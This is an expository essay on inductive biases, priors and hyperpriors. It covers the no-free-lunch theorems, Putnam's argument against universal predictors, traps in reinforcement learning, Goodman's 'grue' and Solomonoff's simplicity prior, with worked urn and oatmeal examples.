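# Inductive biases and hyperpriors: what determines which environments an intelligent system can learn

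## What inductive biases, priors and hyperpriors are

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data equally well. A learner is any system that uses past observations to predict or to act, such as a child working out what a new word means, a spam filter or a large language model. Its environment is whatever process produces those observations and, if the learner acts, responds to its actions. Any finite set of observations fits many rules that give different predictions, so the observations alone never determine which prediction to make. The learner's bias selects among these rules, and the resulting prediction is right only if the bias suits the environment.

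### From Hume to machines

David Hume raised this difficulty in 1739. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because similar-looking loaves have done so, and Hume asked what reasoning leads from those past cases to the expectation. *The Problem of Induction* (Henderson, 2018) reconstructs his answer as a dilemma. The inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot establish that principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from past experience to the future already assumes it. Hume concluded that people make the inference out of custom. After meeting flame and heat together many times, they expect heat when they see flame.

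In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell turned this into a point about machines. Imagine a program that must label cases yes or no, and let it consider every possible way of labelling them. After training, a great many labellings still agree with all the examples. Now take a case the program has not seen. For each surviving labelling that marks it yes there is a twin, identical everywhere else, that marks it no, and the twin has survived too. The vote splits exactly in half, on every unseen case, however long the training goes on. The program can repeat the answers in its examples, and that is all it can do. Mitchell called the missing ingredient bias, and Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote his definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. (The no-free-lunch theorem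 extends the argument to all learners, which do equally well on unseen cases when one averages over every possible labelling.)

In statistics, "bias" means the gap between a method's average answer and the truth, so it changes when the truth changes. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, reserves "inductive bias" for the learner's own disposition, which stays the same whatever the truth is. For example, a program that fits only straight lines has the same inductive bias on all data, but it has a large statistical bias only when the data are curved.

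### Excluding hypotheses and ranking them

The straight-line program has a restriction bias, which means it excludes some hypotheses altogether. A preference bias keeps hypotheses available but ranks them, as when a program can represent any rule but tries short ones first. Many learners have both kinds of bias. Lecture notes by Riddle (1999) contrast two classic algorithms on this point. Candidate elimination searches exhaustively through an incomplete set of hypotheses. ID3, which builds decision trees, searches only part of a complete set, working from simple trees towards complex ones. Riddle considers preference biases more desirable. Data can overcome a low ranking, but it can't bring back a hypothesis that the learner has excluded.

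An example from Gordon and desJardins shows why the choice of bias matters. A learner must work out which blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. If it prefers size and colour to shape, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable; if it considers only shape, it may conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit the two examples. When a small blue sphere arrives, the learner that considered shape gets it right, because shape determines whether a block rolls.

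### Three priors on the same red balls

A prior is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities assigned to hypotheses before the learner sees any data. Excluded hypotheses get probability zero, and preferred hypotheses get higher probabilities than the others. When data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave the data, then rescales the results to sum to one.

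Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* (2007) illustrates the effect with an urn of red and white balls. Three learners watch someone draw balls from it one at a time, and every ball so far has been red.

The first prior gives every sequence of colours the same probability. After four reds, "four reds, then red" and "four reds, then white" are still equally probable, so the probability that the next ball is red is 1/2, as it is after any other sequence. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), Carnap considered a hundred observed objects and found that the forecast was the same whether all hundred had a given property, or fifty, or none. He wrote that adopting this prior would mean never letting past experience influence expectations.

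The second learner assumes that the urn has some unknown proportion p of red balls, that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that each ball goes back after the draw. Its forecast is the average of p, weighted by the probability that each value gives to the draws. For ten reds out of ten, that is the integral of p¹¹ divided by the integral of p¹⁰, or 1/12 divided by 1/11, which is 11/12. In general, n reds in N draws give (n + 1)/(N + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and Zabell (1989) gives the derivation.

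The third learner knows that the urn started with five red and five white balls and that nobody puts drawn balls back. After four red draws, one of the six remaining balls is red, so the learner's forecast for red on the next draw is 1/6.

| Reds drawn so far, with no whites | All sequences equally probable | Unknown proportion, uniform | Five red and five white, no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
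| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 2/7 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 6/7 | 0 |

All three learners start by giving red a probability of 1/2, but from the same evidence one concludes nothing, one comes to expect more red and one comes to expect less. A learner's prior is the probability it gives to every whole sequence, not its opening estimate, as Yudkowsky stresses in a companion essay, *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007). Before seeing any evidence, the three learners already give a run of four reds different probabilities, 1/16, 1/5 and 1/42 respectively.

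The first two learners both treat all possibilities alike but have different priors, so equal treatment does not pick out a single neutral prior. Four draws have sixteen possible sequences but only five possible totals of red, from none to four. The first learner gives equal weight to the sequences and the second to the totals. Only one sequence gives four reds, while six give two reds, so equal weight on totals favours uniform runs over mixed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes this as a bias towards the uniformity of the world. Carnap built his own system on the equal weighting of totals. He conceded that only its consequences, and nothing in the definition itself, could justify the choice. Henderson concludes more broadly from such cases that the prior may be exactly where empirical assumptions enter an inductive inference.

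### Priors over priors

A fourth learner does not know which of the three descriptions fits the urn, so it gives each a probability of one third. This prior over priors is called a hyperprior. After four red draws, the learner gives a probability of about 70% to the unknown proportion, 22% to equally probable sequences and 8% to the five-and-five urn, and its probability that the next ball is red is about 0.71. It has learned about both the colour of the balls and the kind of urn they come from.

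The distinction between a prior and a hyperprior is arguably only a matter of description, because mixing three priors over sequences yields another prior over sequences. A reader commenting on *Priors as Mathematical Objects* makes the same point about statistical practice, where the line between the two is not sharp. Gordon and desJardins grant that a learning program that revises its own biases as it runs is itself just another bias, but they keep the levels separate so that engineers can correct or add to one without changing the others.

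The separation matters more when a learner meets many urns. The learner may be able to apply what it learns about the kind of urn to the next one, but not what it learns about one urn's contents. An overhypothesis is a general claim about what hypotheses in a domain look like. The standard example is "each bag holds marbles of one colour". A learner convinced of this needs to see only one marble from a new bag to know the colour of the rest. A hyperprior assigns probabilities to overhypotheses, so that experience can strengthen or weaken them.

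### Priors that nobody wrote down

Few working systems explicitly list hypotheses and assign each a probability, but a neural network still has a prior. The network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs match the examples. Engineers set the weights at random before training starts, and each random setting makes the network compute some function. Across many random settings, certain functions turn up far more often than others, and those frequencies are a prior over functions.

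Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this prior on a problem small enough to examine closely. Their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs, which gives 128 possible cases, and learned from 64 of them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such set of 64 examples but differ on the other cases. A learner that picked among these functions at random did no better than chance on the unseen cases, as Mitchell's argument predicts. The networks also fitted all 64 examples, but they predicted the unseen cases far better when the target function was simple, because their prior gave simple functions much more weight.

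The researchers changed the prior and almost nothing else by widening the spread of the networks' random starting values from 1 to 8. This weakened the preference for simple functions and made predictions on simple targets markedly worse. On very complex targets, the networks did badly with either spread. The experiment isolates initialisation as a source of bias, but the manipulation works only for networks with one type of internal unit (tanh), and the seven-input puzzle is far simpler than language modelling.

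Architecture and training also contribute. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the architecture determines which functions a network can express, and the training procedure selects among those that fit the data equally well. The architecture of a large network excludes very little, so, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, theorems showing that neural networks can approximate any function cannot explain why they predict well on new cases. Explaining that requires some preference among functions. The common practice of keeping the weights small during training may provide one. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that minimising the overall size of the weights acts as a strong prior in favour of functions that short programs can compute. It is less clear how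 far practical training procedures achieve that minimum.

Mitchell's argument still applies to neural networks, because every learning method has restrictive inductive assumptions, as Sterkenburg argues in *Solomonoff induction* (2026).

### What makes an environment learnable

An environment is learnable for a given learner if that learner comes close to the best possible performance with feasible data and computation. For example, the third learner above can easily learn the five-and-five urn, but the first cannot learn it at all.

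Statistical learning theory defines learning more narrowly. A learner learns a class of hypotheses if, for any margin of error and any level of confidence short of certainty, there is a sample size that brings it, with that confidence, within that margin of the best hypothesis in the class, whatever process generates the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the best hypothesis in the class may still be bad. They separate approximation error, which comes from a class that lacks a good hypothesis, from estimation error, which comes from failing to find the best one in the class. Limited computation can also make a learner fail, even when the class contains a good hypothesis and there is enough data to find it.

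A learner's prior may give the truth no weight. Suppose the balls always alternate between red and white. All the learners above ignore the order of the draws, so after a thousand balls the second still gives the next one a probability of 501/1002, or 1/2, of being red. More data will not help, because alternation is not among its hypotheses. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, saw the same defect in the programs of their day, which could not learn a new concept if the fixed language they used to state concepts could not describe it. They proposed that programs should extend the language themselves.

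A learner may give the truth some prior probability, but too little for the data available. Suppose it gives strict alternation, starting with red, a prior probability of one in a million and spreads the rest evenly over all sequences. Each ball that fits the pattern doubles the odds in favour of alternation. The odds are about even after twenty balls and about a thousand to one in favour after thirty, so a learner that sees thirty balls succeeds. For a learner that must act after ten, the odds are still nearly a thousand to one against the truth. Griffiths shows that the amount of data matters in the same way when fitting curves. He repeatedly drew ten noisy points from a quadratic function and fitted polynomials to them. Eighth-degree polynomials, which include the true curve, were right on average but varied greatly from sample to sample, and quadratics did much better. With a hundred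 points, the difference in variability almost disappeared.

Finally, the truth may have ample weight and the data may be enough to identify it, but finding it may still take too much computation. Ciphers are the clearest case. A short program and a secret key generate the whole stream, and a modest amount of output may in principle be enough to identify the key, but ciphers are designed so that no feasible search would find it. Ordinary learning programs have milder forms of this problem. Gordon and desJardins mention searches that get stuck on a mediocre hypothesis, or that reach the right one too late to use it.

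Little of this is disputed, but people disagree about where a fitting bias comes from and how general it can be. Some hold that only facts about a particular environment can justify a bias, so no bias is universal. Others think a single preference for simplicity is enough. A third view is that learners can acquire their priors from experience, and a fourth is that evolution or engineers must build in the important ones.

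## The view that no learner is universal and only facts about the world can justify a bias

On this view, a bias is an assumption about the environment, and only facts about that environment can justify it. A learner that suits one environment will fail in another, so no general-purpose bias can serve when those facts are missing. Three mathematical results support the view. They concern labelling unseen cases, predicting sequences, and acting where some mistakes are permanent.

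### Counting the unseen cases

David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Suppose a bowl's kind determines whether it is tasty. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possibilities for those two, and the table shows how many predictions the learner gets right under each.

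| Predictions for the two unseen kinds | Truth: both tasty | Truth: only A tasty | Truth: only B tasty | Truth: neither tasty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only A tasty | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B tasty | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither tasty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every row averages one right answer out of two, the same as tossing a coin. This average doesn't depend on which six kinds the learner tasted or what it found, because the count doesn't use the six known results. Every learner therefore gets half of the unseen kinds right on average over all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds.

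The theorem applies to perverse learners as well as sensible ones. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists with the same favourite learning methods. One chooses among them by cross-validation, testing each method on data held back from its training and keeping the best, while the other runs the same tests and keeps the worst. Averaged over all possible targets, the second scientist predicts new cases as well as the first. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to construct targets on which the second scientist does better, and that nobody would choose a method this way. But he argues that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that no one has managed to write down.

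He extends the argument to all of science. If the cases are possible experiments and the labels are their outcomes, a complete labelling amounts to the laws of a universe. Two universes can agree on every experiment done so far and differ on all the rest, so scientists cannot tell from past results which one they are in.

### What the averaging assumes

Critics have focused on the count's equal weighting of the four possibilities. Equal weights amount to the prior under which every sequence of coloured balls is equally probable and a run of reds changes no forecast. In 1995, R. Bharat Rao and colleagues argued that an earlier version of the result, published by Cullen Schaffer in 1994, describes a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible by definition. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz points out that equal weights are a strong assumption, because over infinite sequences of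 yes and no they give probability 1 to the claim that no computer program could generate the sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, likewise object that the theorem ignores the structure of the real world.

Wolpert answers that he uses the equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not believe that all targets are equally probable. His underlying result is a formula for a learner's expected score, which multiplies the learner's score on each possible target by that target's probability and adds up the products. A learner therefore does well when its high scores fall on the probable targets. Showing that the real probabilities are unequal does not settle which learner they favour. Wolpert also proves that every learner has the same expected score when one averages over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to the targets.

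That last step does not justify the equal weights, because it averages uniformly over lists of probabilities and so makes the same assumption one level up, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe. They add that the burden is on Wolpert to give an argument for the uniform distribution, and that he has not done so. They seem right, so the theorem does not show that all learners are equally good in the actual world. But the formula behind it does show that a learner's performance depends on how well it matches the world, which is all the view requires.

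Another version of the theorem, which doesn't involve averages, is that for every learner there is some task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. Suppose both of the learner's predictions in the oatmeal example are wrong. A learner that happened to favour the correct labelling from the start would get both right. In their textbook, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove the same for larger problems. If a learner sees at most half of the possible cases, there is a labelling on which its expected error is above one quarter, although another learner makes no errors.

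This version rules out a learner that succeeds on every task where success is possible. It does not imply that all learners are equal or specify how often the bad tasks come up.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

These proofs allow the truth to be any labelling, including one with no pattern. A defender of universal learning might therefore require success only on sequences that some computer program could generate. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no program succeeds on all of them. He was arguing against Carnap's attempt to find a general logic of induction. *Solomonoff induction* gives a short version of the proof.

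For any program that reads the colours of the balls drawn so far and gives a probability for each colour of the next one, there is a computable sequence of draws that it never learns to predict. To build this sequence, we run the program before the first draw and make the first ball the colour to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less, choosing red if both colours get exactly 1/2. We then run it on this one-ball history, choose the second ball in the same way, and carry on for ever. The sequence is computable because these instructions are themselves a program. The original program never gives more than 1/2 to the colour that comes next, so its forecasts never converge on the truth. A different predictor that follows the instructions is right every time.

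This method easily defeats Laplace's rule of succession. The rule starts by giving each colour a probability of 1/2, and ties go to red, so the first ball is red. The rule then gives red 2/3, so the second ball is white. With one ball of each colour, the forecast returns to 1/2, so the third ball is red. Red then gets 3/5, so the fourth ball is white. The balls simply alternate between red and white, which is an easy pattern to spot.

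Adding a check for alternation to Laplace's rule would improve it, but Putnam's construction would then produce a new sequence that defeats the improved rule. The philosopher Gordon Belot has proved that for every computable predictor, there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and more, and also one that succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. So no computable predictor is best, but some are better than others, contrary to Wolpert's claim that all predictors are equivalent.

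A predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence exists mathematically. It gives each computable predictor a positive weight, averages their forecasts, and shifts weight towards those that have done well. By Putnam's argument, however, no program can compute this mixture, and the same is true of Solomonoff's universal prior. The argument also applies to more powerful machines. If a predictor can consult an oracle that reveals which programs eventually halt, Putnam's construction, using the same oracle, yields a sequence that defeats it.

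Putnam's result concerns the worst case. To produce the hostile sequence, the environment must in effect contain a copy of the predictor, which would be a strange coincidence if the predictor is complicated. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, make this point about learners that act. They say that the world does not in general appear to be adversarial, but they allow an exception for environments that are themselves learners, since two learners that model each other could enter an arms race of growing complexity.

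### Doors that do not open again

A predictor's errors do not change what it observes next, but an agent (a learner that acts) can cut itself off from the rest of its environment.

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors, neither of which opens from the inside. Behind one it will receive a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it will receive nothing. The good door is on the left in environment L and on the right in environment R, and the two environments are otherwise identical.

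A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. Let q be the probability that the agent's policy picks the left door. Its expected reward per step is q in L and 1 − q in R, whereas an agent that knew the environment would get 1. Since q and 1 − q add up to 1, at least one of them is 1/2 or less, so no policy does well in both environments. An agent's regret is the reward it forgoes compared with the best policy. Over T steps the regret is (1 − q)T in L and qT in R, so in one of the environments it is at least T/2 and keeps growing in proportion to time.

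*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It requires much weaker assumptions than the other two impossibility results, since it holds even if there are only two hypotheses, the agent knows both in advance, and it has unlimited computing power. A single observation would be enough for a predictor to tell L from R, but the agent can get that observation only by going through a door.

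### Which environments an agent can learn

The most important condition is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied an agent that starts with a countable list of environments and a prior over them. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, updates its beliefs and draws again. If the true environment is on the list and mistakes are recoverable, the agent's regret per step falls to zero. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) relies on a similar condition, under which a wrong action causes only a temporary loss. For environments where early mistakes can do permanent damage, the paper gives only a weaker, worst-case guarantee.

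Under a looser standard, an agent is asymptotically optimal if the reward it can expect from its present position approaches the best available from there, regardless of what it has already lost. An agent shut behind the bad door meets this standard, because all actions there are equally good. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that this is odd but think it is unavoidable in environments with traps. With this standard, Leike and colleagues no longer need to assume that mistakes are recoverable. Their agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in any environment on its list.

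Some agents cannot meet even the looser standard. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent that acts without randomising is asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment a program could generate, at least if a program can also compute how the agent discounts future rewards. The proof compares two environments with the same two actions, up and down. In the first, up always earns 1/2 and down earns nothing, so an agent that does well there must eventually stop making long runs of down. The second is identical until that moment, after which a long enough run of down unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent never makes that run, so it never discovers the difference and stays at least 1/4 below the best it could do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

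Lattimore and Hutter then relaxed the standard again and asked only that the agent's average shortfall go to zero, which permits mistakes that become ever rarer. No computable deterministic agent meets this standard either, because an environment can compute the agent's next action and reward only the other one. This is Putnam's construction with rewards added. An uncomputable agent can succeed if it discounts the future geometrically, so that each step's reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. But if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, success can be impossible for any deterministic agent, and they give an example.

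*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that explores at random, with a higher probability the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. If it plans only a bounded distance ahead, its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, including those that involve chance.

Such guarantees depend on persistent exploration, which is dangerous in environments with traps. Jan Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore the traps too. Agents that explore less depend on having a good prior. According to *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), a Bayesian agent can fail to become optimal even if it considers only finitely many deterministic environments and gives each of them nonzero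 weight. Leike and colleagues recall an even worse result, that for any policy that earns some reward, there is a prior bad enough to make a Bayesian agent stick to it.

Plaut and colleagues sort approaches to the "Heaven or Hell" problem into three groups, which assume that the agent can recover from any error, give it enough prior knowledge to avoid the fatal ones, or let it ask for help. Their own agent can ask a mentor what to do in an unfamiliar situation, and it assumes that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. They prove that its regret compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time, even when some errors are permanent. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as situations differ in more ways. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on regret over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With ten numbers,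 halving the bound on regret per step takes about four million times as many steps.

Each way of dealing with traps relies on something the agent could not safely have learned for itself: that its errors can be undone, that certain actions are fatal, or that the mentor knows better. Traps may therefore be the strongest part of the case for this view. Putnam's sequence is constructed to defeat the learner, and one can hope that nature is not, but cliffs and poisons can be fatal without being designed to harm anyone.

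### "Grue" and the facts behind an induction

Philosophers reached a similar position through a different argument. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. People who generalise from "green" expect emeralds first examined after the date to be green, but people who generalise in the same way from "grue" expect them to be blue.

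Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. Let "bleen" be "grue" with the two colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, and would find "green" the contrived word. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves a formal counterpart, which is that after any finite amount of data, a change of description language can reverse which of the hypotheses that still fit the data has the shorter description.

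The advice to expect the future to resemble the past is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the respects in which they should be alike. Many Bayesians accept that logic cannot determine those respects. They hold, following Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, that rationality requires coherent probabilities, updated by Bayes' rule, but no particular prior. Colin Howson, who defended this position in 2000, treated Bayesian reasoning as a kind of logic. Bayes' rule leaves the choice of prior open, just as deductive logic leaves open the choice of premises. Evidence therefore justifies a conclusion only relative to a prior, so someone who starts out nearly certain that emeralds are grue and updates correctly makes no error of reasoning. *Solomonoff induction* describes this as the establishment view among Bayesians, but notes that in 2025 de Canson disputed both the view's historical pedigree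 and its success.

John Norton's material theory of induction, set out in 2003, goes further and rejects every universal scheme, including the Bayesian one that Howson kept. Norton compares inferring that all bismuth melts at 271°C because some samples do with inferring that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. The inferences have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. According to Norton, local facts like these license inductions, and no universal rule does. On his theory, mineralogy would justify expecting unexamined emeralds to be green rather than "grue", since their colour comes from traces of metals such as chromium, and nothing known about these metals depends on when someone first looks at a stone.

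Hume thought that all inductions rest on one principle, the uniformity of nature, and he found no way to justify it. If Norton is right, Hume was wrong to look for a single principle. Elliott Sober argues that Hume wrongly inferred from the fact that every induction needs some assumption that they all need the same one, which is like inferring from the fact that everyone has a mother that everyone has the same mother. Marc Lange disputes the view that inductions rest on local facts, arguing from the history of science that researchers have made inductions in fields where they had hardly any background theory to draw on.

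### The regress of facts

Norton's theory raises the question of how anyone knows that samples of an element share a melting point. Chemists learned this by generalising from samples, so another fact has to justify their inference, and a further fact has to justify the inference to that one. Sober admits that such assumptions always need justifying in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the local view may avoid Hume's circle but lead to an endless regress.

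Norton denies that the regress does any harm. In his later work he argues that inductive support needs no foundation, because facts from different fields support one another like the stones of an arch, and none has to come first. Thomas Kelly, among others, doubts that this escapes scepticism. False beliefs can also support one another, and a community with a sufficiently complete grue-like science could defend it with the same argument.

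Samir Okasha gives a more modest defence. He finds the regress less worrying than Hume's circle, in which all inductive reasoning depends on a single untestable assumption. In the regress, each challenge concerns one particular claim, which is also how scientists argue. A chemist who doubts a reported melting point for bismuth asks about impurities in the sample without questioning the uniformity of nature.

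Muhlstein traces the regress back through time. Researchers build their beliefs into learning programs, and they got those beliefs from science and culture, which in turn drew on biological evolution. The chain starts from an arbitrary guess, and each later learner inherits a prior from earlier ones and improves it. This account could explain how learners came to have biases that fit their environment, but it does not prove, as Hume had asked, that those biases will continue to fit.

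### Meta-induction

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Schurz tries to stop the regress mathematically with meta-induction, a strategy that tracks how well every available prediction method has done and gives more weight to the forecasts of the most successful ones. He builds on the work of Hans Reichenbach, who conceded that nobody can prove that induction will succeed but hoped to prove that it succeeds if any method does.

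*Solomonoff induction* proves a theorem from the field on which Schurz draws. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened incurs a loss of −log p, so that confident mistakes bring the largest losses. If a pool of methods is combined into a weighted mixture, and one method starts with weight w, then on any sequence the mixture's total loss exceeds that method's by at most −log w. This is because the probability the mixture gives to the whole sequence is a sum that includes w times the probability the method gives, so it cannot be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms yields the bound. For 1,000 equally weighted methods and logarithms to base 2, the excess is at most about 10, however long the sequence. Over a million forecasts, that averages at most about 0.00001 per forecast.

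The proof does not assume that nature is uniform. If soothsayers began to outperform scientists, the mixture would come to follow the soothsayers. Schurz concludes that meta-induction needs no justification from experience. He argues that meta-induction in turn justifies relying on ordinary scientific induction, because scientific induction has the best record so far.

Wolpert argues that a good record alone is no reason to expect further success. In his example, two professors, Smith and Jones, design search algorithms, and Smith's have won on most of the problems tried so far. Averaged over all possible universes, choosing Smith's algorithms works no better on new problems than choosing Jones's, even if Jones only ever offers random search. In a later reply to Schurz, Wolpert grants that meta-induction has a real advantage, but says it lies in how two methods' errors are related on the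 same sequence, not in their average errors.

A small example shows how both can be right. On each of three mornings, the oats are either tasty or not, which gives eight possible histories. One learner predicts "tasty" every time. A meta-inductive learner starts with "tasty" and then copies whichever of "always tasty" and "never tasty" has the better record, choosing "tasty" when they tie. Over the eight histories, each learner gets 12 of its 24 predictions right, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. But the meta-inductive learner wins less often than it loses, and by a larger margin, finishing two correct predictions ahead in one history, one behind in two, and level in the other five.

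So meta-induction limits how far a learner can fall behind the methods it knows about, without relying on any facts about the world. This guarantee is valuable, but it does not fully answer Hume's question, because the mixture may do badly if every method in the pool does badly. Enlarging the pool to include every computable method brings back Putnam's problem, since no program can then compute the mixture.

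### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every learner needs a bias but reject the conclusion that no learning method is better justified than any other. Wolpert's theorem treats a learner as a fixed function from data to conclusions, but many standard methods also take a model as input. The model is a set of candidate rules or a prior that the user supplies for the task, and it contains the bias. We can then use learning theory to determine whether the method makes good use of whatever model it receives.

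Their main example is choosing the candidate rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose there are N candidate rules and n training examples, drawn independently from the same source. Then the expected error of the chosen rule on new examples exceeds that of the best candidate by at most the square root of (ln N)/(2n), whatever the source is. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, this is about six percentage points. A learner that chose the rule with the most errors would come just as close to the worst candidate. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee relative to the best method it compares, and choosing the method with the highest cross-validation error likewise converges on the worst.

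None of this contradicts the no-free-lunch theorem. When there are many possible cases and one averages over every way of labelling them, each candidate rule is wrong about half the time, so a learner that comes close to the best candidate does little better than guessing. Wolpert further objects that such bounds hold the target fixed and average over the data sets it might have produced, whereas a scientist has one data set and does not know the target. He argues that applying the bounds to the scientist's situation requires probabilities for the targets. He also objects that the bounds count cases the learner has already seen, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the difference is usually negligible in practice.

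Their argument shows that some methods use the same assumptions better than others, but, as they say, it does not justify the assumptions. If none of the candidate rules is good, the method still picks the best of them. The requirement that examples come independently from one unchanging source is a further claim about the environment. Asking what supports these assumptions soon leads beyond machine learning and back to Hume's problem of induction.

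This suggests that mathematics justifies how a learner uses its bias, while facts about the environment justify the bias itself. This division works best when someone has written the bias down. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that deep neural networks do not separate cleanly into a method and a model. Their users can see that some bias makes them work but cannot easily state it, so it is hard to say which facts about the world would justify it.

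## The view that one preference for simplicity is enough

People who hold this view agree that every learner needs a bias, but they think a single one, a preference for simple hypotheses, suits almost every environment anyone wants to learn. Ray Solomonoff gave the idea a mathematical form in 1964, when he proposed one prior for all inductive problems, and researchers have since found a similar preference in neural networks. Rathmanner and Hutter present Solomonoff's prior as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and Occam's razor, which keeps only the simplest. Solomonoff kept every computable hypothesis but gave the simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter say this arguably solves the problem of formalising the best possible inductive inference.

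### Building the universal prior

Solomonoff's hypotheses are computer programs that read the observations so far, written as a string of 0s and 1s, and give a probability for each possible next symbol. Programs are finite strings, so they can all go on one infinite list, which includes Laplace's rule, strict alternation and every weather model a computer could run.

Each program needs a positive weight, and the weights must add up to no more than 1. Solomonoff halved the weight for each extra bit of length, so a 20-bit program gets 2⁻²⁰. The total stays within 1 as long as no program is the beginning of a longer one. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on get weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1.

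The learner makes a forecast by applying Bayes' rule to this infinite list, just as the learner with a hyperprior applied it to three descriptions of the urn.

An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no much shorter program will reproduce it. The universal prior favours strings of low complexity. It can also be defined by feeding coin tosses, as a stream of 0s and 1s, to a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. A string's prior probability is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string. The first 20 tosses match a given 20-bit program with probability 2⁻²⁰, and a shorter program is more likely to come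 up, so strings that short programs can print have a higher prior probability.

As Putnam's argument implies, no program can compute this prior. Some programs run for ever without producing another symbol, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so nobody can list exactly the programs that always deliver a forecast. In about 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, avoided this problem by including the programs that stop producing symbols. A program can list this larger class, and the class contains its own weighted mixture. But *Solomonoff induction* shows that the mixture's forecasts are still uncomputable. A program can calculate guesses that converge on the right forecast, but nobody can ever tell how close the latest guess is.

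### A total cost of twenty bits

The bound behind meta-induction also applies to the universal prior. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log w(i), where w(i) is the hypothesis's starting weight. If that weight is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the excess is at most 20 bits, whether the data contain a hundred symbols or a trillion. If the hypothesis also predicts every symbol correctly and with certainty, its own loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 20 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the true next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

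A good argument for giving every hypothesis some weight is that giving one zero weight can lead to unlimited losses. Laplace's rule gives no weight to alternation, so if the balls alternate between red and white, it loses about a million bits over a million balls. A mixture that gave alternation a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and Laplace's rule the rest would lose at most 20 bits. If the balls did not alternate, including the extra hypothesis would add little more than a millionth of a bit to the loss.

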